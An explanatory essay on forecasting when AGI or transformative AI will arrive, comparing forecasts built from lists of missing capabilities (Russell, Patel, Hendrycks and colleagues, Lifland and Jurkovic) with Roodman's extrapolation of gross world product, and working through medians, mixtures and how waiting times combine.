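# Forecasting AI timelines from missing capabilities and from economic history

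## What are the two ways of forecasting, and what does each one date?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or influence on the world. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of cognitive work a person can. Forecasting methods include surveying experts and projecting computing power. Another method starts from what AI systems still cannot do, and another from thousands of years of economic growth.

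A forecaster who works from missing capabilities lists the abilities that general intelligence seems to need, removes those that existing systems already have, and estimates how long researchers will take to develop the rest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell drew up a list of this kind, which includes cumulative learning, the ability to build new knowledge on old. If the forecaster's list omits something essential, AGI will probably arrive later than forecast, and if two entries turn out to be the same problem, it may arrive earlier.

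Forecasting from economic history extrapolates the growth of gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, and requires no opinion about AI systems. Scholars have estimated GWP back into prehistory, though the estimates get rougher the further back they go. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, points out that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. He fitted a statistical model to this acceleration and projected it forward. In the median projection, growth becomes explosive in 2047. AI enters the forecast only afterwards, as the most plausible cause of such growth.

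### Distributions, medians and mixtures

A "timeline" is properly a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches the stated level, and a careful forecast of either kind spreads the probability over many years. People often give only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. Forecasts with the same median can differ greatly. Of two people with a median of 2047, one may be nearly certain that AGI will arrive in the 2040s, while the other gives a 20% chance that it arrives before 2030 and a one-in-three chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

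In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) describe a standard way of getting a probability distribution from an expert. The analyst asks for the value that the outcome has a 1% chance of falling below, then for the 25%, 50% and 99% values, and builds the curve from the answers. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If someone is 98% sure of a range, the truth should fall outside it in about 2% of cases, but in the studies the paper cites, it typically did so in more than 25%. Weather forecasters were an exception, which the paper explains by the fact that they face the same kind of question repeatedly and soon see the answer. AGI forecasters have had no such practice, so a narrow AI timeline deserves some suspicion whichever method produced it.

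A mixture is a weighted average of several distributions, and its median can be far from the average of their medians. Suppose one forecaster spreads all probability evenly over 2030 to 2040 and another spreads it evenly over 2040 to 2100. Their medians are 2035 and 2070, which average to about 2052. An equally weighted mixture has its median at 2040, because half of its probability lies before that year.

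### The events behind the dates

AGI has no agreed definition, and small changes in wording can change the forecast date substantially. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. It separates three stages that forecasts often conflate: a system shows the capability, organisations put it to use, and society changes as a result.

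Transformative AI belongs to the last stage. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it as Open Philanthropy's term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is defined by AI's effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what a system can do, a contrast also found in *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the internet forum LessWrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. It sets a far higher bar than ordinary speech, in which "transformative" can describe any important technology. Roodman is confident enough to name only two marked accelerations of the human economy in the last 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

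Writers on economic forecasting commonly call growth explosive when world output rises by 30% a year or more, which doubles the economy in under three years. Roodman uses "explosion" in a stricter, mathematical sense, to mean that output reaches infinity in a finite time. In his model, growth is superexponential: the percentage rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, and growth passes 30% a year somewhat before that.

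Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman acknowledges that the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He suggests reading it as a sign that output may still rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system may break down if growth destroys an input it depends on.

The two methods therefore date different events. The missing-capabilities method estimates when some system, perhaps a single one in a laboratory, will have all the abilities that current systems lack. The growth model estimates when world output will take off, which requires factories, power stations and a great many users as well as a capable machine. It is hard to say how far apart the two events could be. Sarma and colleagues quote a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.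 The survey's 2047 matches Roodman's only by coincidence.

### Kahneman's committee

The two styles of forecasting are usually called the "inside view" and the "outside view". The terms come from Kahneman and Tversky's work, and Kahneman liked to explain them with an embarrassing story about himself.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts how he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education in the 1970s that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. He assembled a team to design the course and write the textbook. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

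Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a dean at the Hebrew University and the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. Of those that finished, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, yet it was as hopeful as everybody else's. The team carried on and completed the book eight years later, but by then the Ministry had lost interest, and no one ever used it.

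The guesses on paper were an inside view, a forecast built from the details of the case at hand. They were based on the number of chapters and the time the first two had taken, with a little extra added for safety. Fox's answer was an outside view, a forecast built from the record of similar cases. Those cases form a reference class, and how often an outcome occurs in that class is its base rate.

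Inside-view forecasts tend to be too short. Kahneman and Tversky explain that planners leave out individual mishaps because each is unlikely, but many such mishaps could happen during a long project. With twenty independent ones at 5% each, the chance that at least one happens is about 64%. A forecaster who adds up the time needed for each missing capability is in much the same position as the committee counting chapters.

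The story proves less than people sometimes think. Kahneman himself calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke. He argues for the outside view on the general ground that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. AGI may have no such class. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky described some problems as essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases, and gave as an example the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. They wrote that the expert has to rely on the particulars in such problems. Predicting when AGI will first arrive looks much more like predicting the date of that cure than like predicting when a textbook will be finished.

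### What people mean by "outside view"

The term "outside view" has spread well beyond reference classes. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists things he had heard people call an outside view. They include base rates, deference to experts, a gut feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction, and trend extrapolation, for which his example is dating AGI by extending the trend in gross world product (GWP). A well-known timelines model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra is on both this list and his list of inside views.

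He objected that the word lends hunches undeserved prestige, because people use it to claim the support that forecasting research gives to reference classes. He proposed dropping both terms and naming the actual technique.

One reviewer of the post objected that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful word. Another reader kept both terms because they seemed to mark a real difference between looking for patterns (outside-style reasoning) and looking at mechanisms and causes (inside-style reasoning). That distinction seems to fit the two methods here, since a growth curve is a pattern and a list of missing capabilities is a claim about mechanism, but it gives no reason to trust the growth curve more.

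The current loose sense of "outside view" is a practical danger because it covers methods that give very different dates. In 2020, a forecaster posting as datscilly used the rule that a thing has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research was then 64 years old, counting from the Dartmouth summer conference of 1956, so the rule gave a median of 2084. Roodman's trend, which is also an outside view in this sense, gives 2047, 37 years earlier.

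Roodman's paper also uses "inside view" differently from the AI debate, where it usually means a forecast based on what AI systems can and cannot do. In the paper, it means the ordinary economic expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Roodman bases this on specifics of the present economy. Even on the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Output per person in the United States has risen by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the faster growth of poorer countries looks like temporary catching up. The 0.7% and 1.7% rates add up to close to 2.5%.

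Roodman's outside view gives a startling forecast and his inside view predicts more of the same, whereas in Kahneman's story the outside view was sobering. The terms alone therefore don't determine which view will give the earlier date.

### The thread of August 2020

In August 2020 Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace opened *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines* on LessWrong and asked people to post their timelines to human-level AGI as full probability distributions. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that set off much of the discussion, was a few months old. Participants used Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought, to divide the years from 2021 to 2100 into intervals and give each a probability. Any remaining probability covered AGI arriving after 2100 or never.

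Fourteen people posted forecasts, and the organisers combined them into a mixture, weighting each by the reader votes its comment received. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* (Ngo, 2020) reports that the mixture had a median of June 20, 2047, and a most likely date of November 2, 2033. The most likely date is more than thirteen years before the median because the curve peaks early and has a long tail of later dates. The individual medians ranged from June 2030 to some time after 2100.

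The 2047 figure is unreliable because votes reflect what readers liked, and the forecasters could see one another's answers. Ngo offered the numbers mostly out of curiosity, since the question was loose and people had answered different versions of it. Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, would count a system as AGI only if it made no "silly" mistakes. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, dated transformative AI instead. Another participant took AGI to mean the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress, and had a median of 2079. A commenter on Ngo's summary quoted the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for transformative economic growth was 2093. An update to the comment reported that the median had moved to 2189 within about a week. A crowd forecast that can shift by 96 years in a week gives little information about the date, but it does suggest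 how differently people answered when the question was about growth.

One of the fourteen forecasts, posted by SDM, used both methods. SDM worked through Russell's list of missing capabilities, arrived at a peak around 2050, and cited Roodman's work as economic evidence for roughly the same period. SDM defined AGI as an agent-like system that can plan towards a goal and carry out the plan. If many separate AI services together did most economically useful tasks instead, SDM would say AGI had never been developed. Such a world might still see explosive growth, which is the event Roodman dates.

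## Which capabilities do forecasters say are still missing?

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) identified the problems that remain by imagining how an attempt at human-level AI would fail. He pictured AI's leading experts joining a single team with unlimited resources and combining all their best ideas into one system. He expected the system to break in the real world. It would not understand what was going on, foresee the results of its actions or know what people wanted, and faster computers would only produce the wrong answers sooner. He described four remaining problems: understanding language, cumulative learning, discovering actions and managing mental activity.

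### Russell's four items

Russell uses "understanding language" to mean reading well enough to learn from a text. One of his examples is a school-test question for children of about nine, which asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. The question doesn't say that people wear the skates, that the race is between the people, or that "surface" means what they skate on, but a child knows all this and picks blacktop at once.

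Russell thought general intelligence needs this ability because so much human knowledge is in the form of language. A machine that could really read would gain what more than a hundred billion people have learned over tens of thousands of years, and he thought it impractical for a machine to rediscover all that from raw sensory data. But reading requires knowledge, most of which comes from reading. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to solve this problem with NELL, a program that read the web from 2010 to 2018. It collected over 120 million supposed facts but rated only 3% of them as trustworthy, and human experts regularly had to remove errors, such as the claim that Nepal is also known as the United States.

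Russell's main example of cumulative learning is the detection of gravitational waves by physicists at the LIGO observatories in September 2015. The waves came from two black holes that had merged about 1.4 billion years earlier, and they stretched and squeezed space by roughly one part in 2.5 sextillion. The physicists could recognise them because they had already worked out the signal's expected shape from Einstein's theory of general relativity, which rested on centuries of earlier physics. Russell saw no plausible way for a learner to detect a black-hole merger from raw sensory data in one step, however much data it had, so he thought a general intelligence must be able to build on earlier knowledge as scientists do.

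A cumulative learner has to know which facts bear on a question. For example, traffic on San Francisco's Bay Bridge depends on the day of the week and on baseball games, but not on the masses of colliding black holes. In 2019, human engineers usually chose the relevant facts for the machine. The learner also has to invent concepts. A robot watching people play backgammon can state the rules more briefly once it has the concept of a double, and programs could already invent concepts of about that complexity. But the number of concepts a program might try becomes enormous for a serious scientific theory.

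Russell considered the ability to discover actions the most important step towards human-level AI. Discovering actions means finding useful units of behaviour that are larger than a single movement. Engineers can train a robot to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but then the engineers already know what standing up is. Russell wanted a robot that starts with only the ability to send currents to its motors and discovers for itself that standing up is useful for walking and seeing over walls. People inherit most of their actions from their culture and occasionally add new ones. Travelling by plane in 1910 required research, letters and negotiations with aviation pioneers, whereas a traveller today can treat buying a ticket as one step in a larger plan.

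Managing mental activity means choosing what to think about. Russell's example is the 2016 Go match between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. For every move, AlphaGo repeated one kind of small computation millions or billions of times, adding a branch to the tree of possible continuations and evaluating the position at its end. Lee probably did no more than a few thousand computations per move, but they were of many kinds. He could divide the board into separate fights, aim to keep a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves because they ignored a threat. Russell thought general intelligence needs this flexibility because an agent in the real world has too many possible next actions to consider them all.

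### How people plan over months

Discovering actions and managing mental activity together make long plans possible. Russell estimates that a doctorate takes about a trillion actions, counting each command the brain sends to a finger. Nobody could plan a doctorate by comparing sequences of such commands. Half a page of typing takes roughly 1,000 keystrokes, and even with only two options at each step, a 1,000-step plan has 2^1000 possible sequences, or about 10^301.

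Abstract actions make the planning problem smaller. A doctorate can be divided into ten large steps, such as choosing a topic and writing the thesis, each of those into ten smaller steps, and so on. Twelve levels are enough to cover a trillion actions, but the student has to break down only the current step at each level, so the working plan never holds more than about 120 steps, ten per level. Later steps stay vague. Russell's own plans as he wrote the chapter were similar: finish the section, have lunch, watch the World Cup final, move back to Berkeley in early August and finish the book.

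A planner needs a stock of abstract actions to plan in large steps. Even with them, it may waste effort on details that don't matter until next year if it has poor control over its own thinking. In 2019, programs could already fill in and carry out a layered plan if people supplied the layers. Researchers mainly lacked a way for a machine to construct the layers itself.

Russell has divided the problem in different ways. In getAbstract's interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he named planning over long time scales in place of discovering actions, and again called it the most important item. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he mentioned language, decisions over long timescales and the cumulative use of knowledge, but not managing mental activity.

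### Lists from 2025 and 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that the main ability missing from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, is getting better at a job by doing it. This is usually called continual learning, meaning learning that continues after training. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, but with a model he could only keep rewriting the instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, a method by which no child would learn to play.

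The models did learn within a session. Once Patel had rewritten a few bad paragraphs of an essay himself, a model could start making good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Having the model summarise the session helped only partly. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, often undid improvements he had worked hard with it to find, because the summary left out the reason for them.

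Patel's continual learning is close to Russell's cumulative learning, but a system could have one without the other. It could remember every preference of its employer without ever inventing a concept as useful as mass, or it could invent such a concept and lose it by the next day.

Patel also doubted that models would soon reliably do long jobs on a computer, such as spending a week chasing receipts and filing a small firm's taxes. He did not list reasoning as a missing capability, because he thought the best models of 2025 really did reason.

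Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the informal list into a scored one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They score ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on a century of intelligence-test results. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

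| Ability | Example of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long video | 2% | 4% |
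| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Describing images, rotating shapes mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

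The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. The tests are simple tasks for a person, such as naming someone they met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to the standard discussed earlier in the week. The team called this ability perhaps the most significant bottleneck because, much as Patel argued, a model without it has to relearn the context in every interaction. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

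Other writers emphasize tasks people do at work. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd said AI still lacked the ability to do novel research, run a company, perform physical tasks such as making a sandwich, and complete tasks that last several days. His example of a long task was a children's Pokémon game that the leading models of the time could not beat.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a September 2026 blog post by the consultancy Forrester, accepts that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Forrester's definition is easy to meet, since it requires only some degree of self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. Even so, the post makes the same complaint Patel made fifteen months earlier, that Astra can learn during a session but "the learning dies with the run". It adds that current models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months or negotiate trade-offs as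 a colleague would.

| Missing ability | Lists that include it |
|---|---|
| Learning that lasts and builds up | Russell, Dwarkesh Podcast, Hendrycks and colleagues, Forrester |
| Planning or carrying out long tasks | Russell, Dwarkesh Podcast, Todd |
| Working with images and screens | Dwarkesh Podcast, Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Language comprehension | Russell |
| Managing one's own mental activity | Russell |
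| Recall without made-up facts | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Working memory, hearing, speed | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Novel research, running a company, physical skills | Todd |
| Negotiating trade-offs with colleagues | Forrester |

Forecasters most often list lasting learning as missing, followed by the ability to do long tasks. Language comprehension appears only on Russell's list, the oldest, and GPT-5 has since received full marks for reading and writing. Managing mental activity also appears only on that list, perhaps because it is hard to observe from outside. When a system fails at a week-long job, an observer can't easily tell whether it forgot something or spent its effort thinking about the wrong things.

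### The four claims behind a list

Anyone who forecasts from a list like this makes four claims, all open to challenge: each item is necessary, each is missing now, the items are distinct, and the list is complete.

Russell's own example casts some doubt on whether flexible control of thought is necessary. AlphaGo had nothing like Lee Sedol's control of thought, but beat him by doing vastly more computation. Russell would answer that this works only because Go is small and uniform, and that the same design could not cope with a world in which plans run to billions of steps. That seems right about AlphaGo, but it doesn't rule out some other substitute for flexible control.

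People also disagree about whether continual learning is necessary, and for what. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, argued on Patel's podcast that companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress stalled, because data on those tasks is easy to collect. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel replied that under a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case, since a worker who never learns the context of a job isn't very useful. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay, but thought other weaknesses held the models of 2025 back on most useful tasks. He also thought AI would probably automate AI research before it could learn on the job from as few examples as the best humans. If he is right, AI doesn't need human-level continual learning to automate AI research, which is one of the developments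 that matter most to a forecast.

*A Definition of AGI* requires a score of 100% for AGI, so every item is necessary by definition. This standard is strict, because a deaf adult would fail most of the hearing tests, yet nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence.

The total also doesn't show how much each gap matters, so GPT-5's 57% shouldn't be read as 57% of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. Adding the scores lets a strength in mathematics make up for missing memory, whereas multiplying them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because each scored zero on at least one ability.

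Claims that an ability is missing go out of date quickly and depend on what the tester allows. *A Definition of AGI* leaves the grading to human judgment. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory fixes the list of abilities but leaves other decisions to the tester, such as how to adapt human tests to machines and what memory conditions to run them under. A tester who let a model consult notes saved the day before might well score it above zero for long-term memory.

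The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games. Forrester reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' software and 99.9% with OpenAI software that improved its memory. Whether Astra can handle unfamiliar games therefore depends partly on which set-up a forecaster counts.

The items are probably not distinct either. A robot that discovers standing up has found a new action and formed a new concept, so progress on Russell's cumulative learning might also bring much of his action discovery. Deciding what to think about next can be seen as choosing among mental actions. Russell merged and dropped items in later versions, which suggests that he did not take the boundaries very seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues call their ten abilities deeply interdependent, and they cite research finding that AI systems' abilities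 correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. If one cause drives progress on most of the items, a forecaster who treats them as separate problems will count some of the work twice.

The hardest thing to check is whether a list of missing capabilities is complete. Russell wrote that it wasn't obvious that anything else of great significance was missing, and that the only way to be sure was to build the system and see. Hendrycks and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. It leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how of particular jobs, so a system could score 100% on it and still be unable to replace many workers.

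Some gaps may also be invisible until researchers have closed others. Russell's 2019 list doesn't mention making up facts, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as a major weakness of GPT-5. The problem is much easier to notice in a system that answers almost any question fluently, and no such system existed in 2019.

### Scale, tools and longer context

The most common objection to a list of missing capabilities is that existing methods may already be on course to supply them. In 2022 Russell called it overly optimistic to think that more data or computing power would be enough. The language systems of the time processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any human has ever read, yet their understanding was still brittle and often parrot-like. He thought it likely that over the next decade researchers would stop relying on deep learning alone and move towards systems built on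 logic and probability theory. GPT-5's full marks for reading and writing three years later count against his scepticism about language, although a good test score doesn't prove understanding in his demanding sense. Those marks also don't settle whether existing methods can supply memory, where GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4.

Developers have mostly relied on workarounds for missing memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions". One is a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so that it can reread a whole project each time. Long contexts require a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and the researchers think they fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Another workaround is to let the model search a store of documents, but this does not give it a memory of its own that changes with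 experience. The researchers suggest that a real solution might be a small added module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it works.

Greenblatt thought the gap was one of degree. In his view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, already does something similar. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he noted that both were improving. He thought ordinary further training would solve the podcast tasks Patel complained about, and that companies hadn't packaged it as an easy feature. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to the same essay that developers might close the gap by retraining a model on its recent work every week, then every day, and later replacing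 this clumsy arrangement with something better.

Patel had considered a version of this idea, in which a model might take general feedback from its user and set itself practice problems, but he thought it sounded really hard and doubted it would carry over to every kind of work. None of the three offered an experiment that would decide the question, so the dispute rests largely on different guesses about how much existing training methods can achieve.

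Forecasters can avoid much of the argument over whether a workaround counts by defining the missing ability as a level of performance. The test in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay is whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would by then. Nightly retraining or an enormous context window would be an acceptable way to pass.

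## How is a list of missing capabilities turned into a date?

To turn a list of missing capabilities into a date, a forecaster has to judge how long each gap will take to close, and whether researchers must close the gaps one after another or can work on them all at once. Either judgment can change the date by decades.

### SDM's forecast

In the August 2020 thread, SDM based a forecast on Russell's four items and GPT-3. The model had impressed SDM, who could imagine a larger version giving near-human replies to written prompts within a few years. But SDM expected scaled-up versions to remain poor at long-term planning, which in Russell's terms requires discovering new actions and managing mental activity.

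SDM therefore thought AGI before 2025 very unlikely. Researchers would only have time to scale up existing methods in five years, and SDM generally expected continuous progress rather than a sudden jump. AGI by about 2035 seemed reasonable if systems much like current deep learning were enough, because researchers would have about fifteen years to add layers that handled planning and the discovery of actions. SDM called this "probably my 'inside view' answer", but also gave a lot of weight to later dates, with a peak around 2050.

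SDM based the 2050 peak on the pace of past milestones. SDM imagined a similar list drawn up in 1960, which would have had two more items, efficient search and basic perception. SDM roughly estimated that researchers had efficient search by the 1980s and image recognition by 2015, and would have language comprehension by 2025. That left cumulative learning, which better reinforcement learning might supply, and the two planning items, for which SDM had "no idea". This progress had taken about six decades, so it seemed odd to SDM that researchers would finish the rest in one. If progress had become twice as fast, the rest would take three more decades, which gives 2050.

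SDM described this calculation as very oversimplified. The calculation assumes the three remaining items will take about as much work as the three earlier ones, and the doubled research speed is a guess. With no speed-up the same method gives 2080, and with a fourfold speed-up it gives 2035, which is also SDM's inside-view answer. A twofold difference in the assumed speed of research is therefore enough to account for the gap between SDM's two dates.

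SDM added that Roodman's growth model suggested a similar date, around 2050. Both dates come from extrapolating a past pace, so their agreement does not show that a list of missing capabilities and economic history lead to the same date. When SDM considered what existing systems lacked and how researchers might supply it, its estimate was 2035, about fifteen years earlier than either extrapolation. The agreement is also weak evidence because SDM had no data that fixed the speed-up at two.

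Another participant in the thread thought AGI might need only two major breakthroughs: a memory that allows lifelong learning, and a way for a system to keep running and revise its work instead of stopping after each answer. Both overlap with Russell's items, but this participant thought researchers could achieve them by 2030, so people who largely agree about what is missing can still disagree by twenty years about the date.

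### Perez's product

The AI researcher Ethan Perez also posted a forecast in the thread. He began by asking whether existing techniques would lead to AGI at all, by which he meant a single model that can see, talk, act and reason. He divided the work into three stages and gave each a probability of succeeding. AGI from existing techniques needs all three, so he multiplied them:

3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4

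Perez gave a one-quarter chance that existing techniques would be enough for AGI. If they were, he expected AGI between 2024 and 2037, with a median of 2029. His full forecast combined this with a separate distribution for the other three quarters of his probability, so its median was not 2029. He gave existing techniques about a 12.5% chance of producing AGI by that year, which is half of one quarter.

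Multiplying the figures is valid if each one is the chance that a stage works given that the earlier stages have worked. People often judge each stage separately, which tends to make the product too small. Success at one stage usually suggests that the general approach is sound, so it should raise the estimate for the next.

This matters more in a long chain. Ten steps at 60% each have a joint probability of 0.6%. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* reaches its low figure by multiplying a chain of this kind. It gives a 40% chance to one step, inventing a way to train AI systems by trial and error without doing the trials one after another. A commenter replied that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and the forecast covered twenty, so slow training might not be an obstacle. If the commenter is right, the step should be removed, which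 makes the final probability two and a half times as large.

Perez's forecast is less vulnerable to this mistake because the failure of a stage only moved probability to his other distribution, in which AGI arrives by another route.

Writing a forecast in parts also makes it easier to correct. Ngo observed in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* that readers could easily spot surprising probabilities when forecasters tied them to specific assumptions. Ben Pace, one of the organisers, first gave a 30% chance that the world would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI unilaterally. After a reader called this far too optimistic, he cut the figure to 15% and had it cover the collapse of civilisation as well. Perez also changed his forecast in the comments.

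### How the waits combine

Suppose that three capabilities are missing, that each takes ten years to develop on average, and that the chance of success each year doesn't depend on how long researchers have been trying. The last assumption is natural if the missing piece is an unknown idea, because years of failure are then little evidence that it is near. The waiting time for each capability then has an exponential distribution, and the chance that it is still missing after *t* years is e^(−t/10). Half of such capabilities are developed within about seven years, but a few take so long that the average is ten.

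If one advance would close all three gaps, the median wait is the median for a single gap:

e^(−t/10) = 1/2, so t = 10 × ln 2 ≈ 7 years

If different teams work on the three gaps at the same time, AGI arrives when the slowest team finishes. The chance that all three have finished is the chance for one team multiplied by itself three times:

(1 − e^(−t/10))³ = 1/2, so 1 − e^(−t/10) ≈ 0.794 and t ≈ 16 years

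If nobody can start on a gap until the previous one has closed, the waits add up. Writing x for t/10, the chance that fewer than three gaps have closed is

e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2)

This equals one half when x is about 2.67, so the median is about 27 years. If the forecaster has overlooked a fourth gap of the same kind, the bracket gains the term x³/6 and the median rises to about 37 years.

| Arrangement | Median wait | Chance of AGI within 10 years |
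|---|---|---|
| One advance closes all three gaps | 7 years | 63% |
| Three gaps, worked on in parallel | 16 years | 25% |
| Three gaps, one after another | 27 years | 8% |
| Four gaps, one after another | 37 years | 2% |

Three forecasters could agree on every item and every waiting time and still have medians twenty years apart, so a forecaster who gives only a list and a date has left out one of the most important assumptions, which is how the items combine. Russell's items don't clearly fit any one row. Many laboratories work on different problems at once, which favours the parallel case, but a system may need a stock of useful actions before it can learn to choose among them well. The items also overlap, so one discovery might close two gaps.

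### The "benchmarks and gaps" method

The most detailed recent forecast from a list of missing capabilities is *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task done by the best engineer at the leading AI company. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must also be able to run thirty times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, and each copy must finish tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. This is a narrower target than AGI because the system doesn't have to choose research directions.

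The method starts with RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI systems would reach a score of 1.5, roughly the best human score after eight hours of work on each task. The best AI system in early 2025 scored about 0.6.

A system could reach that score and still be a poor engineer, because RE-Bench tasks are short, need little background knowledge and are scored automatically. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of AI progress. The forecasting company FutureSearch made separate estimates. The table gives the medians, with Lifland's 80% ranges in brackets.

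| Gap | What a system must do to cross it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change code spread over more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Work from a vague description without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
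| Parallel projects | Handle several connected codebases | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | Work on AI companies' actual projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run in enough copies and at enough speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Do whatever the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the first gap was by far the largest. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their estimate for this gap drew on METR's finding that time horizons were doubling every few months. Their estimate for cost and speed drew on data about how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling. The estimates for the other gaps were much less rigorous.

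Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone to include all the earlier ones and add something harder, so the gaps come one after another. Each estimate covers only the work left after the previous milestone, so adding the gaps isn't quite the same as adding three independent ten-year waits. Lifland gave parallel projects a median of only 1.4 months because he thought a system that could handle long tasks and large codebases would already have most of the skills.

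A computer simulation draws a length for every gap, adds the lengths together, and repeats this thousands of times. The draws are correlated, so when one gap is long, the others tend to be long too. This spreads the totals more widely than independent draws would. The median total is also higher than the sum of the medians in the table, because a gap can take years longer than its median but only a few months less.

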